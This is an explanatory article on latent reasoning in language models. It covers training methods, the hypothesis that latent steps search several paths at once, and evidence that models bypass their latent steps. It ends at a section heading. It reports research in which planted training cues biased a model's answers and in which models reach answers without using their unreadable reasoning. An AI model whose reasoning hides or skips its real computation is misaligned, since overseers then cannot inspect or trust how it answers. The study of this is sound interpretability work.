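# Shortcuts in latent reasoning models and the effect of supervision strength

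## What latent reasoning is and how models are trained to do it

A latent reasoning model is a language model that works on a problem for several rounds without writing anything, then writes its answer. In each round, the network reads a vector it has just computed back in as its next input, where an ordinary language model would read in a word. Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024) developed the best-known method, Coconut, at Meta and described it in *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*. Other groups have since built many variants. Latent reasoning saves computation because a few vectors replace a paragraph of written working, but it is hard to inspect because people can't read vectors as they read sentences. Researchers disagree about what the vectors contain and whether the answer depends on them, and much of that disagreement stems from how these models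 are trained.

### Written steps and latent steps

Language models read and write text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At the input, an embedding (a vector of numbers) represents each token. The network passes the embeddings of the text so far through its layers and arrives at one vector for the last position, the hidden state. An output layer then converts the hidden state into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. Write $E(x_i)$ for the embedding of token $x_i$, $F$ for the network and $W$ for the output layer:

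$$h_t = F\big(E(x_1),\dots,E(x_t)\big), \qquad p(x_{t+1}\mid x_1,\dots,x_t) = \mathrm{softmax}(W h_t)$$

The model picks a token from this distribution, adds it to the text and starts the next pass.

In chain of thought, the model writes out its reasoning steps before it gives the answer. This helps because one pass through the network has a fixed number of layers, which limits how many operations can build on one another. Once the model has written an intermediate result, the next pass takes it as input and can continue from there, so each written step lengthens the computation. Writing the steps is slower, though. On school arithmetic, Hao and colleagues measured 0.26 seconds per problem for a small model that writes its steps, against 0.03 seconds for one that answers immediately. They also object that most tokens in a chain serve only fluency, while the few that require real planning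 get about the same amount of computation as the rest.

Something else happens at each written token. The hidden state of GPT-2, the small model in many of these experiments, has 768 numbers, and picking a token discards everything in them except which vocabulary entry came out. Latent reasoning skips the picking. Cui, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Latent Reasoning Methods Perform Under Weak and Strong Supervision?*, set this out as a change to the loop above. If the question has $n$ tokens and the model takes $T$ latent steps, the hidden state at one position becomes the input embedding at the next:

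$$e_{t+1} = h_t, \qquad h_{t+1} = F\big(E(x_1),\dots,E(x_n),\,e_{n+1},\dots,e_{t+1}\big), \qquad t = n,\dots,n+T-1$$

After $T$ rounds text resumes. The output layer goes back to work, and the model writes its answer token by token in the ordinary way. Some methods put a small extra network in the loop, so that $e_{t+1}$ is a transformed version of $h_t$. Each latent step takes up a position of its own in the sequence, and later positions can attend to it just as they would to a written token. (Another family of models runs the same layers repeatedly at a single position; those work differently.)

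Special marker tokens open and close the latent stretch. Hao and colleagues tried a classifier that let the model decide when to stop, but a fixed number of latent steps worked about as well, so they kept the fixed number. Six is the usual number. With six latent steps, their arithmetic model took 0.09 seconds per problem, about a third of the time it took with written steps. They also hoped that a vector might hold several possible next steps at once, because it never has to become one particular word. This idea led to the hypothesis that latent steps search many paths in parallel.

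### Training a step that has no right answer

When a model learns to write out its reasoning steps, the training data contain the correct token at every position. A latent step has no such target because nobody knows what its vector should be.

The simplest approach is to train on questions and answers alone and let gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a network's weights to reduce its error, determine the vectors. This is possible because the whole loop is differentiable, so the error at the answer flows back through every latent step, but it does not work well. Hao and colleagues trained GPT-2 this way and got 14.4% on school arithmetic, slightly below the 16.5% of a GPT-2 that answers immediately. On a logic task the two scores were 76.1% and 76.7%. Since training latent steps on answers alone gave no improvement on either task, all four methods below also use written steps somewhere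 in training, though they differ in where they use them.

One problem from the arithmetic data illustrates all of them. John's grass grows half an inch a month. He cuts it back to 2 inches whenever it reaches 4, and each cut costs him $100. How much does he pay in a year? The written steps are 4−2=2, 2/0.5=4, 12/4=3 and 100×3=300. Below, $Q$ is the question, $s_1,\dots,s_K$ are the written steps, $z_1, z_2,\dots$ are the latent steps and $a$ is the answer.

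**Coconut** replaces written steps with latent ones in stages. Training starts with ordinary chain of thought. At stage $k$ the first $k$ written steps disappear, $k \times c$ latent steps take their place, and the model learns to continue from there:

$$\mathcal{L}_k = -\log P\big(s_{k+1},\dots,s_K,\,a \mid Q,\,z_1,\dots,z_{kc}\big)$$

For arithmetic, Hao and colleagues set $c=2$. In the first stage, two latent steps replace 4−2=2, and the model writes the other three equations and the answer. By the third stage, six latent steps have replaced three equations, and only 100×3=300 remains in writing. The last stage keeps the six latent steps and removes any remaining written reasoning, so the model goes straight from the latent steps to the answer, 300. Training is slow because $n$ latent steps require $n+1$ sequential passes through the network.

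The loss never compares a latent step with the equation it replaced. Hao and colleagues say that the objective does not push the vectors to compress the removed text, and rewards them only for making the later text easier to predict. They consider this an advantage, because the model may find a better representation than language offers. It also means that the training signal weakens as training goes on and written steps are removed, because the remaining written steps are the only thing in Coconut that carries information about individual steps. (In the original description, these steps are targets along with the answer. *Training Continuous Chain of Thought Models* (2026) writes the stage loss with the answer as its only target.) On the logic task, Hao and colleagues used one latent step per written step and six stages after the initial one, with five epochs (passes through the training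 data) per stage and 50 epochs in all. The solution paths there average 3.8 steps, so for a typical problem no written steps remain by the fourth stage, and the model has only the answer to predict for about 30 of the 50 epochs.

**CODI** dispenses with the stages. Shen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *CODI*, train a single network on two tasks side by side. As a teacher it learns to write the steps and the answer. As a student it takes six latent steps and then writes the answer. A third term pulls the student towards the teacher:

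$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CODI}} = \alpha A_{\text{tea}} + \beta A_{\text{stu}} + \gamma D, \qquad D = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{l=1}^{M}\big|\,\mathrm{sg}[u_l] - v_l\,\big|$$

The first two terms are the ordinary prediction losses of teacher and student. The third, $D$, measures the distance between the teacher's hidden state $u_l$ and the student's $v_l$ in each of the network's $M$ layers, at the colon token in "The answer is:". The symbol sg (stop gradient) means that this term updates only the student. Shen and colleagues chose the colon because the hidden state there, just before the answer, already contains most of what the model has worked out. They argue that reading a chain of thought shifts this hidden state, and that the student can learn to produce the same shift from its latent steps.

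A small two-layer network in the feedback loop transforms each hidden state before it goes back into the model. Shen and colleagues also delete the last written step from the teacher's data. If that step were 100×3=300, the teacher could copy 300 to the colon, and the student would learn to match a copied number instead of the trace of a calculation. On arithmetic, the method brought GPT-2 to 43.7% accuracy, almost level with the 44.1% of the same model with written steps.

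CODI trains the network to match a teacher's hidden state, but no term in its loss compares a latent step with a target. Cui and colleagues describe this as a match between final latent states, but Shen and colleagues place it on a text token after the latent steps. That token can attend to the question as well as to the latent steps, so the loss would be just as low if the network found a way to reach the teacher's hidden state from the question alone.

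*SIM-CoT* (Wei, Liu and colleagues, 2025) addresses individual steps directly. Wei and colleagues began by adding latent steps to Coconut. Training became unstable, and in one configuration accuracy fell to 12.5%. The failed model's latent vectors had become nearly identical to one another. When Wei and colleagues passed them through the output layer to see which tokens they resembled, they found mostly numbers, and the plus and minus signs had disappeared. They concluded that Coconut and CODI do not specify which latent step should encode which written step.

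Their remedy is a second network, a decoder with the same architecture as the model. For each $k$ it receives the latent step $z_k$, with neither the question nor the other latent steps, and has to write out $s_k$. For the grass problem it must produce 4−2=2 from the first vector and 2/0.5=4 from the second. With $y_{k,1}, y_{k,2},\dots$ for the tokens of step $k$, the losses are

$$S = -\sum_{k}\sum_{t}\log q\big(y_{k,t}\mid z_k,\,y_{k,<t}\big), \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{SIM}} = w_1 S + w_2 R$$

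where $q$ is the probability that the decoder gives to each token, $S$ is the step loss, $R$ is the usual loss on the final answer, and $w_1$ and $w_2$ are weights. The error in the decoder's output flows back into $z_k$ and from there into the main model, so the main model learns to produce vectors from which the decoder can recover each step. After training the decoder is no longer needed, and answering costs no more than before. SIM-CoT is an addition to other methods and works on top of either Coconut or CODI. On arithmetic with GPT-2 it raised Coconut from 36.6% to 44.8%, and CODI only from 42.0% to 42.6%.

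The step loss guarantees at most that the written step can be recovered from the vector, which may also hold other information. More importantly, the answer has a separate loss, and neither loss requires the model to use the stored step to get the answer. A model could store 4−2=2 in the first latent step so that the decoder can recover it, but compute the answer, 300, in some other way.

**CoLaR** (Compressed Latent Reasoning) gives each latent step a numerical target. *Think Silently, Think Fast* (Tan, Li and colleagues, 2025) splits the written chain into groups of $c$ consecutive tokens and merges the embeddings in each group into one vector. Cui and colleagues call this averaging, and it is similar, but Tan and colleagues divide the sum of the embeddings by $\sqrt{c}$ instead of $c$. The embeddings of different tokens are largely uncorrelated and centred near zero, so a plain average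 would have only $1/c$ of the usual variance, and the network would receive inputs on a scale it wasn't trained on. Dividing by $\sqrt{c}$ preserves the variance.

An added component, the latent head, then learns to predict the next merged embedding $\bar e_i$ from the current hidden state. It outputs a mean $\mu_i$ and a spread $\sigma_i$, and the loss is the negative log-likelihood of the true value:

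$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{latent}}(i) = -\log p\big(\bar e_i \mid \mu_i,\sigma_i\big)$$

This version underfitted on easier data, and Tan and colleagues also offer an alternative, a squared error with a bonus for a wider spread. A second loss, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{comp}}$, trains the model to predict one randomly drawn token from each group, and then the answer after the groups. Training minimises the sum of the two losses.

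At run time, CoLaR samples a vector from the predicted distribution and feeds it back into the model, so the same question can lead to different latent steps on different runs. The other three methods are deterministic until the answer starts. The number of latent steps also varies, because the ordinary output layer signals when to stop. During training, $c$ changes at random, so the user can choose the degree of compression afterwards. Tan and colleagues add an optional reinforcement learning stage, in which the model samples several latent chains per question and training strengthens the ones that end in a correct answer.

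Of the four, CoLaR constrains its latent steps the most, but not completely. A group of five tokens can begin in one equation and end in the next, so a latent step need not correspond to a step of reasoning. And because the target for a group is a sum, it is the same vector whatever order the tokens are in.

### Weak and strong supervision

Cui and colleagues sort these methods by how closely training ties a latent step to written content. Under weak supervision, training shapes latent steps only through later text, the final answer or one final state, as in Coconut and CODI. Under strong supervision, training ties each latent step to a particular written step or group of tokens, as in SIM-CoT and CoLaR. Other papers classify supervision differently. *Training Continuous Chain of Thought Models* groups SIM-CoT with Coconut and CODI as indirect supervision, and *What Makes Effective Supervision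 in Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) distinguishes supervision of the outcome, of the trajectory and of single latent states.

Cui and colleagues use "SIM-CoT" throughout their experiments to mean SIM-CoT on top of CODI, the better of the two combinations. Their strongly supervised model is therefore a weakly supervised one with the decoder loss added. They run CoLaR at a compression of five, which turns a chain of 25 tokens into five latent steps, close to the six that the other methods use.

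The labels describe how fine-grained the training signal is, but none of the four methods has a loss term that requires the answer to use the latent steps. In all four, the network can attend to the question while it writes the answer, so a latent step can meet every training requirement and still contribute nothing to the answer.

### Two tasks and two small models

Most experiments on latent reasoning use one or both of two datasets. The first, GSM8K-Aug, consists of school arithmetic problems. Researchers made it by using GPT-4 to expand the training set of GSM8K, a collection of word problems, to 385,620 problems. The test set has 1,319. The written steps for each problem are one to eight equations like those in the grass problem, with no prose. Each answer is a number, so a random guess is almost never right. GPT-2 gets 16.5% of these problems right when it answers immediately, so it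 must be doing some calculation in a single pass or recognising problems of a familiar type.

ProsQA is a logic task that Hao and colleagues built to require planning. Each problem lists statements about invented categories and asks which of two categories someone belongs to. One of the problems ends with the question "Is Eva a boompus or gerpus?" Its statements, sorted by subject, are these:

- Eva is a sterpus and a zumpus.
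- Every sterpus is a zumpus and a timpus.
- Every zumpus is a timpus and a jompus.
- Every jompus is a terpus and a rorpus.
- Every timpus is a lorpus and a tumpus.
- Every tumpus is a terpus.
- Every terpus is a gerpus.
- Tom is a storpus and a boompus, every storpus is a boompus, and Max is a rorpus.

The problem lists these statements in scrambled order. The shortest solution has four links: Eva is a zumpus, every zumpus is a jompus, every jompus is a terpus, and every terpus is a gerpus. So Eva is a gerpus. The problem is difficult because the chain forks. From zumpus it can continue to jompus or to timpus. Timpus leads to lorpus, which is a dead end, or to tumpus, from which a longer route also reaches gerpus. From jompus the chain can go wrong by continuing to rorpus. No route leads from Eva to boompus. A model that writes its steps has to choose a branch at every fork before it has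 worked out where that branch ends.

A program generates these problems as graphs, with 23 nodes and 36 links on average. It guarantees a path to the right option and none to the wrong one, keeps the two families of categories about equal in size, and shuffles the order of the options. There are 17,886 training problems and 500 test problems. Random guessing would get half of them right, and GPT-2 already gets 76.7% when trained on questions and answers alone, which leaves much less room than GSM8K-Aug does to distinguish reasoning from guessing. ProsQA is meant as a harder successor to PrOntoQA, a true-or-false task of the same style with fewer distracting branches.

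Most of the evidence comes from two small models, GPT-2 (2019, 124 million parameters) and Llama-3.2-1B (about a billion parameters). Both had already learned ordinary language when researchers fine-tuned them for latent reasoning. Shen and colleagues used this pair, and Cui and colleagues later did the same. Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026) also used it in *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*, where they retrained both Coconut and CODI on three datasets. Only a few experiments use models of seven or eight billion parameters.

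### Two meanings of "shortcut"

Critics of latent reasoning often say that the models take shortcuts. They mean two different things by it.

In a bypass shortcut, the model reaches the right answer without depending on its latent steps. *The Illusion of Superposition?* (Rizvi-Martel, Rabusseau and Mosbach, 2026) describes how this could happen on ProsQA. The model would find the answer in a single forward pass over the question, then copy it through the latent steps. In Eva's case, the model would already have found "gerpus" before the latent steps began, and the six rounds of computation would add nothing. The reasoning might still be sound, because the network may have followed every link from Eva to gerpus inside its layers while it read the question.

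In a cue shortcut, the model gets its answer from a surface pattern in the data. For example, if the wrong option in most training problems belonged to a second person, as boompus belongs to Tom here, a model could learn to reject whatever belongs to the second person without following any links. PrOntoQA has a flaw of this kind. Dilgren and Wiegreffe noticed that every problem in it can be solved by moving, at each fork, to the category with the most onward links, which is also the one the text mentions most often. In one problem, Max is both a vumpus and a lorpus. Two statements lead on from vumpus and only one from lorpus, and the correct path goes through vumpus.

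In *Do Latent Tokens Think?*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2025) planted cues in the training data. They used the Coconut method to train an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on multiple-choice exam questions, about 75% of which had option C as the correct answer. On a test set without this bias, about 70% of the model's wrong answers were C, compared with roughly 30% after training on the original data. In a second experiment, they used open questions that require several facts and added a passage before each one that contained a lot of material about the correct answer but never stated it. A model trained with these passages scored close to 100% when the passage pointed to the right answer, 13% when there was no passage, and almost zero when the passage pointed to a wrong answer. A model trained without them scored a little above 60% in all three cases.

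The model clearly learned the cues. It is harder to tell whether latent steps made it more prone to do so, because Zhang and colleagues ran these tests only on Coconut-trained models, and a model that writes its steps might have picked up the same bias. They point out that the first epoch of the second experiment used only written steps, and that errors in the direction of the planted passage rose from 20% after that epoch to nearly 100% once training introduced latent steps. But the model was also seeing the biased data for the second time in the second epoch, which could have contributed to the rise.

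The two kinds of shortcut can occur separately. A model may ignore its latent steps and still reason correctly within its layers, or it may rely on its latent steps and use them to carry a cue. Researchers can detect a bypass by removing or corrupting the latent steps and checking whether the answer changes. To detect a cue, they can change the data so that the cue no longer predicts the answer. Published work does not always distinguish the two. Cui and colleagues found that most of their models answer ProsQA questions just as well with no latent steps, which is evidence of a bypass. They attribute this result to surface cues in the dataset, which that test cannot detect.

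## The view that latent steps explore many paths at once

At the zumpus fork in Eva's problem, a model that writes its steps has to commit to jompus or timpus. A hidden state can partly represent both, and the next latent step can extend both branches. Encoding several candidates in one hidden state is usually called superposition. Hao and colleagues propose that Coconut learns to work this way, and they liken it to breadth-first search, which extends every open path by one link before going deeper on any of them. In their account, the model also gives each branch a weight and drops the poor ones as it goes. The training data never demonstrate such a search, since each problem comes with a single worked path.

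### Reading a search tree out of Coconut

Because Coconut's training mixes latent and written steps, a trained model can return to text early. Hao and colleagues used this as a probe, fixing the number of latent steps at values from zero to six and having the same model write out the remaining steps. With one latent step on Eva's problem, that step replaces "Eva is a zumpus", and the text starts at the next link, such as "Every zumpus is a jompus". The first category named in the text therefore shows where the latent step has led. The probabilities the model gives the possible names at that point show which branches are still open.

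Their main example concerns Alex, who belongs to four categories: lempus, sterpus, zhorpus and grimpus. After one latent step, lempus has the highest probability, at 0.33. After two, the highest is rorpus, a child of grimpus, at 0.87. A greedy search would have moved to lempus and then chosen among its children, so grimpus seems to have remained an option even though it never had the highest probability. On the same problem, a model trained to write its steps reached a dead end and produced a nonexistent link to continue. Coconut wrote a path to an irrelevant category with one latent step and found the right one with two.

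To check for the same pattern across the test set, Hao and colleagues compared the probability of the top candidate for each problem with the combined probabilities of the top two and top three. If a model has settled on one branch, the top candidate has nearly all the probability, so the three values are almost equal. The values were clearly different after the first latent step and closer together after the second, which suggests that the model first spreads probability over several branches and then narrows to fewer.

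They also suggest that postponing the choice between categories should help because the choice is easier near the end of a chain. A category there has few continuations, so it is easy to tell whether it leads to the target, whereas a category near the start has many. The model's probabilities did separate right from wrong categories more sharply near the ends of chains.

The probe's value of 0.33 for lempus need not mean that later steps work on all four branches, because any language model spreads its probability when the next word is uncertain. The jump to a child of grimpus is better evidence, but it comes from one problem.

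Coconut's accuracy also supports this view. On ProsQA, it scored 97.0%, compared with 77.5% for GPT-2 with written steps and 76.7% for GPT-2 with no reasoning. Written steps improved accuracy by less than a percentage point and used 49 tokens per problem, compared with Coconut's 14. As Hao and colleagues raised the number of latent steps, accuracy improved, and the model produced fewer nonexistent links and less often followed a path to the wrong category.

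This comparison somewhat favors latent steps. The written solutions in the training data contain only the correct path, so the written-step model is never trained on an example of backtracking from a dead end. The gap also depends on the model. When Rizvi-Martel and colleagues repeated the comparison, GPT-2 reached 85.3% with written steps, while a model with 1.7 billion parameters reached 98.3% with written steps and 100% with Coconut.

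### A small transformer that searches in one vector

Zhu, Hao and colleagues (2025) prove in *Reasoning by Superposition* that a transformer can search in this way. Their proof specifies the weights of a two-layer transformer for a version of ProsQA reduced to its graph. The input lists the links, a starting node and two candidate destinations, exactly one of which is reachable from the start.

Take a graph with six nodes, R, A, B, C, G and X, and the links R→A, R→B, A→C, B→C, B→G and X→C. The question is whether a route leads from R to G or to X. Each node $v$ has an embedding $E(v)$ of length one, at right angles to all the others. A sum of such embeddings keeps its parts separate: its inner product with $E(v)$ is zero if $v$ is not in the sum and positive if it is. In the construction, the vector after $c$ latent steps is

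$$z_c = \frac{1}{\sqrt{|V_c|}}\sum_{v\in V_c}E(v)$$

where $V_c$ is the set of nodes within $c$ links of the start and $|V_c|$ is their number. The network gets from $z_c$ to $z_{c+1}$ as follows:

1. In the input, a marker token follows each link. The first layer copies the link's source and its target into separate compartments of the marker's hidden state.
2. The second layer compares $z_c$ with the source of every link. The match is positive only if $z_c$ already contains that source. Attention goes to the matching links, and the layer adds their targets to the vector.
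3. A small feedforward network sets every weight below a threshold to zero and makes the remaining weights equal. This clears away noise, since attention never gives a link exactly zero, and it stops a node with two incoming links from counting double. Rescaling then restores the vector to length one.

On the example graph the vector develops like this:

| Latent steps taken | Nodes in the vector | Weight of each |
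|---|---|---|
| 0 | R | 1.00 |
| 1 | R, A, B | 0.58 |
| 2 | R, A, B, C, G | 0.45 |

At the second step, the vector matches every link except X→C, because it does not contain X. That is five of the six links. A and B both lead to C, so the filter cuts C back to the same weight as the other nodes. To answer, the network evens out the weights and adds the embeddings of the two candidates, G and X. G was already in the vector, so it now counts twice, while X counts once, and the network outputs G. A model that writes one node at a time might have gone from R to A to C, found no link out of C, and had to go back to try B.

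The number of latent steps need not exceed the graph's diameter, the largest number of links on any shortest route between two connected nodes. For written reasoning in a transformer with a fixed number of layers, the best result known to Zhu and colleagues takes on the order of $n^2$ steps for a graph with $n$ nodes. ProsQA graphs have about 23 nodes and shortest paths of about four links, so they need only a handful of latent steps, compared with a bound on the order of $23^2 = 529$ written steps. That many written steps are enough, up to a constant factor, but nobody has shown that written reasoning needs so many. Zhu and colleagues list a lower bound as an open problem, so the true advantage could be much smaller.

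The construction also makes strong assumptions. It requires token embeddings at right angles to each other, which takes at least as many dimensions as there are tokens, but GPT-2 has 768 dimensions for about 50,000 tokens. Every node has to be a single token, and the filter is a hard threshold, unlike the smooth functions in ordinary networks. Zhu and colleagues point out that nearly perpendicular embeddings could need fewer dimensions, but width does seem to matter in practice. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues trained small Coconut models from scratch with a vocabulary of 40 tokens. Two-layer models with 768 dimensions reached about 95% accuracy, while no model with 64 or fewer dimensions got past 68.3%, even with twelve layers.

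Zhu and colleagues also trained a two-layer model from scratch to test whether training finds the kind of weights their proof shows to exist. They used ProsQA problems with solutions of three or four links and gave every node its own token. Coconut solved nearly all the problems, while models with written steps or no steps solved about 75%. A twelve-layer model with written steps solved 83%. The first layer of the two-layer Coconut model learned to copy each link's source and target to the link's marker, much as in the proof's construction. At the first latent step, the second layer gave links from reached nodes an average attention score of 2.12, compared with 0.04 for other links.

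The latent vectors did not weight all reached nodes equally. Zhu and colleagues took the inner product of each vector with every node's embedding in three training runs. At the first latent step, the inner product averaged 5.1 to 5.4 for nodes one link from the start and 6.4 to 6.8 for those on the correct path. It was slightly below zero for unreachable nodes. By the fourth step, it had risen to 9.0 to 9.6 for the correct node, while the average for all nodes at the same distance from the start was 2.1 to 2.3. That average includes the correct node, which may account for most of it. The evidence for several simultaneous candidates is therefore much stronger early in the chain than late, which agrees with the narrowing that Hao and colleagues found in GPT-2.

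### Why training on one path might produce a search

At each stage of this training, the target is the next node on the one path in the data. One might expect the model to learn to put all its weight on a single node. Zhu, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Superposition*, explain mathematically why it might not. They simplify the network heavily. The first layer already copies correctly, the earlier latent steps already contain the right nodes, and the second layer has linear attention and no filter. Only one number is left to learn, the index-matching logit $\mu$, which measures how strongly a latent step attends to links that start from nodes it already contains. If $\lambda_v$ is the weight of node $v$ in the current vector (zero if it is absent), its weight in the next one is

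$$\beta_v = \lambda_v + \mu\sum_{u\to v}\lambda_u$$

The first term keeps what was already in the vector, and the second adds the nodes one link further on. If $\mu$ is zero, nothing new enters the vector. If $\mu$ is very large, nodes with many incoming links crowd out the rest, because the softmax that turns weights into probabilities exaggerates differences. In the example graph, C has two incoming links from reached nodes and G has only one, so a very large $\mu$ would favour C and crowd out G, which is the right answer.

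Under Coconut's loss, Zhu and colleagues show that $\mu$ changes during training in proportion to a simple difference:

$$\frac{d\mu}{dt}\;\propto\; d_{*}-F(\mu)$$

Here $d_{*}$ is the number of links from reached nodes into the correct next node, and $F(\mu)$ is the average of this count over all nodes, weighted by the model's current probabilities. $F$ increases with $\mu$, so $\mu$ stops growing once $F(\mu)$ equals $d_{*}$. For the second latent step in the example, $d_{*}$ is 1 and $F(0)$ is about 0.79, so $\mu$ rises from zero and settles at about 0.89, where C is about 1.7 times as probable as G. If $\mu$ were 10, C would be more than 300 times as probable as G.

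The logit does not always settle. If the correct node happens to have the most incoming links, $\mu$ grows without limit. It also does so under a loss that accepts any reachable node as correct, because that loss does not penalise the model for putting everything on one of them. (In the earlier paper, Zhu and colleagues tried a different breadth-first variant, which drew a random node at the right distance as the target each time. Committing to one node is costly there, and the model's vectors came out much like those of ordinary Coconut.)

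In a trained two-layer model with 96.2% accuracy, Zhu and colleagues measured how much more strongly latent steps attended to links from the newest nodes than to other links. The difference in logits rose to about 60 over roughly 125 epochs and then levelled off, as the theory predicts. With a breadth-first loss, it kept rising. After learning the pattern at the first latent step, the model learned it much faster at the second and applied it at the third and fourth before training on chains of that length, as one would expect if it had learned a general rule for expanding a set of nodes. The plateau is weaker evidence for superposition than it may seem, because a gap of 60 in softmax attention already gives the newest links practically all the attention and reveals little about how evenly the model divides it among them. The proof also treats one graph at a time, with its labels shuffled,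 so it does not cover the mixture of graphs in a real dataset.

### How general the advantage is

Graph search is a special case of work that can proceed in parallel. In *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought*, Xu and Sato (2025) describe a computation as a network of small operations, some of which need the results of others. Adding eight numbers in pairs takes seven additions, but the longest chain of additions that depend on one another is only three. Written reasoning can do one operation per step, so the number of steps grows with the total number of operations, here seven. Latent reasoning can do every operation whose inputs are ready in a single step, so the number of steps grows with the length of the longest chain, here three. This requires a larger model, with enough parameters and width to do all those operations at once.

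They prove this as a theorem about problem classes. $\mathsf{TC}^k$ is the class of problems that a circuit can solve with polynomially many logic gates and a depth of about $\log^k n$, for inputs of size $n$. With about $\log^k n$ steps and a wide enough hidden state, latent reasoning can solve exactly the problems in $\mathsf{TC}^k$, while written reasoning with the same number of steps can solve only problems in $\mathsf{TC}^{k-1}$. Latent reasoning is therefore strictly stronger for that number of steps if the two classes differ, which complexity theorists generally assume but have not proved.

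Written reasoning has its own advantage because the model samples words at random, which lets it run randomised algorithms, such as estimating how many solutions a problem has from repeated trials. Xu and Sato prove, under another standard assumption, that deterministic latent steps cannot do as well on some counting and sampling problems. The result applies to Coconut and CODI, but does not necessarily apply to CoLaR, which samples its latent vectors.

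Their experiments support the theory only indirectly, because they found Coconut harder to train and used looped transformers instead. These models run the same layers repeatedly over the whole input. On graphs of 32 nodes, a looped model decided whether two nodes were connected with 99.0% accuracy after six loops. The written-step models reached 88.2% with 32 steps and 100% with 64. These results show that parallel computation helps on such problems, but not that Coconut's training produces it.

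Others have reached similar theoretical results with different training methods. Gozeten, Ildiz and colleagues (2026), in *Continuous Chain of Thought Enables Parallel Exploration and Reasoning*, show how continuous tokens let a model track several written traces in parallel. They train the model on a set of solution traces per problem, matching its output probabilities to how often each token occurs across the set, so the training demonstrates the alternatives directly. They also construct a one-layer transformer that solves the subset-sum problem (choosing numbers from a list to reach a given total), provided its embeddings are large enough. *MUX* (2026) proves that a weighted sum of tokens can encode an entire search frontier. Its condition for recovering a span of tokens from such a sum is that no two different sets of positions have the same total weight. Weights in the ratio 1:2:4 satisfy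 this, so three tokens combined that way keep their order, which CoLaR's equally weighted sum loses.

### What the search view predicts

If latent steps carry out the search, removing them should greatly reduce accuracy. In the two-layer models that Rizvi-Martel and colleagues trained from scratch, accuracy fell from 94.5% to 13.8% without them. That is far below guessing, so something other than lost search must explain part of the drop. Perhaps the shortened input is unlike anything the models saw in training. In pretrained models fine-tuned with Coconut, however, the same team found that removing the latent steps lowered accuracy on ProsQA by at most one percentage point.

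The view also predicts that the set of candidates will first widen as the search moves outward along the links of the graph, then narrow only when there is reason to reject a branch. Probability spread over arbitrary words would not support the view. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues found part of this pattern in the models they trained from scratch. At intermediate steps, the correct next node had the highest probability, but its wrong neighbours kept substantial probability.

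Finally, the pattern should depend on recurrence, in which each hidden state returns to the network as the next input. In the two-layer construction, each latent step expands the search set once and passes it on. Replacing the fed-back vectors with fixed tokens would prevent this, so the search should stop early. The prediction is less clear for GPT-2, whose twelve layers might cover most of a short ProsQA path in a single pass. Hao and colleagues ran this control using pause tokens as the fixed tokens, and it scored 96.6% on ProsQA, compared with 97.0% for Coconut. They suggest that computing capacity may not be the bottleneck on this task. The two models may still reach their answers in different ways, but tests of the search pattern itself have been less favourable to the view. Cui and colleagues conclude that latent states can encode several possibilities without carrying out a structured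 search over them.

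## The view that models bypass their latent steps

Hao and colleagues designed ProsQA to require search, yet models trained on it with Coconut or CODI answer about as accurately when they take no latent steps. Several teams conclude that these models find the answer while reading the question and that the latent steps add little or nothing, which would be a bypass shortcut. The evidence comes from removing latent steps, corrupting them, and training comparison models on the same curriculum to answer without latent steps.

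### Removing the latent steps

Dilgren and Wiegreffe ended the latent reasoning early, after zero to five of the usual six steps, forcing the model to answer at once. For each problem, they recorded how much of its reasoning the model needed before its answer stopped changing. On ProsQA, GPT-2 trained with Coconut needed none of it on any problem. GPT-2 trained with CODI needed 4.0% on average, or about a quarter of one latent step, and both Llama models needed less than 1%. For models that write out their reasoning, Dilgren and Wiegreffe cut whole steps from the end of the chain. GPT-2 needed 98% of its written chain before its answer stopped changing, and Llama needed 75%.

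Cui and colleagues got a similar result with more methods. They trained models with Coconut, CODI, SIM-CoT and CoLaR in the usual way, then varied the number of latent steps at run time. On ProsQA, accuracy hardly changed for the first three methods, even with zero steps, while CoLaR's accuracy fell to about 50%, the level of guessing.

Rizvi-Martel and colleagues removed the latent steps and compared the probabilities the model gave to the two options, instead of having it write an answer. GPT-2 trained with Coconut scored 99.0% both with and without latent steps. The team repeated the test on three sizes of SmolLM2, a family of small open models. The 135-million-parameter version lost the most, falling from 93.3% to 92.3%. The 360-million version lost 0.7 points, and the 1.7-billion version scored 100% either way. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues suggest that the latent steps may slightly reinforce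 an answer the model already favors.

These results seem to contradict Hao and colleagues, who found that accuracy on ProsQA rose with the number of latent steps. But their model wrote out any remaining steps before it answered, and it could make mistakes in writing them. The later tests made the model answer immediately. Coconut's improvement between zero and six latent steps may therefore have come from no longer having to write the chain. Dilgren and Wiegreffe make a similar point and expect that Hao and colleagues would have found no need for latent steps if they had forced the model to answer immediately.

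A model that can answer correctly without its latent steps might still use them when it has them. To check this, Dilgren and Wiegreffe kept all six steps but replaced each vector with the average vector for that position across a set of other problems. This removes whatever is specific to one problem but keeps what the vectors have in common. Accuracy on ProsQA and PrOntoQA changed by between −0.1 and +0.2 percentage points. Even without latent steps, the models already gave their eventual answer a probability close to 1 on average.

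Vocabulary projection also supports this view. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues projected the hidden state at each reasoning position onto the vocabulary and sorted the categories in the problem into four groups: the correct next one, its wrong neighbours, the final answer and everything else. In a GPT-2 model that writes out its steps, the correct next category scored highest at first, and the final answer did so only at the end. In the Coconut model, the final answer scored highest at every latent step. The researchers therefore describe the model as finding the answer in one pass and then copying it through the remaining steps.

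Dilgren and Wiegreffe use their results to reinterpret one of the main observations behind the search view. Hao and colleagues had found that probability was spread over several candidates after the first latent step and became more concentrated after the second, but they did not identify the leading candidate. Dilgren and Wiegreffe say that it is the model's final answer, so the narrowing would reflect growing certainty about a choice already made. This can't fully explain the narrowing, because in Alex's problem the leading category changed from lempus to rorpus between the first and second latent steps, so it was not the final answer both times. The two teams also prompted their models differently. Hao and colleagues had the model continue the written chain, which requires naming the next category, while Dilgren and Wiegreffe had it give the answer.

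### Answering Eva's question without following the chain

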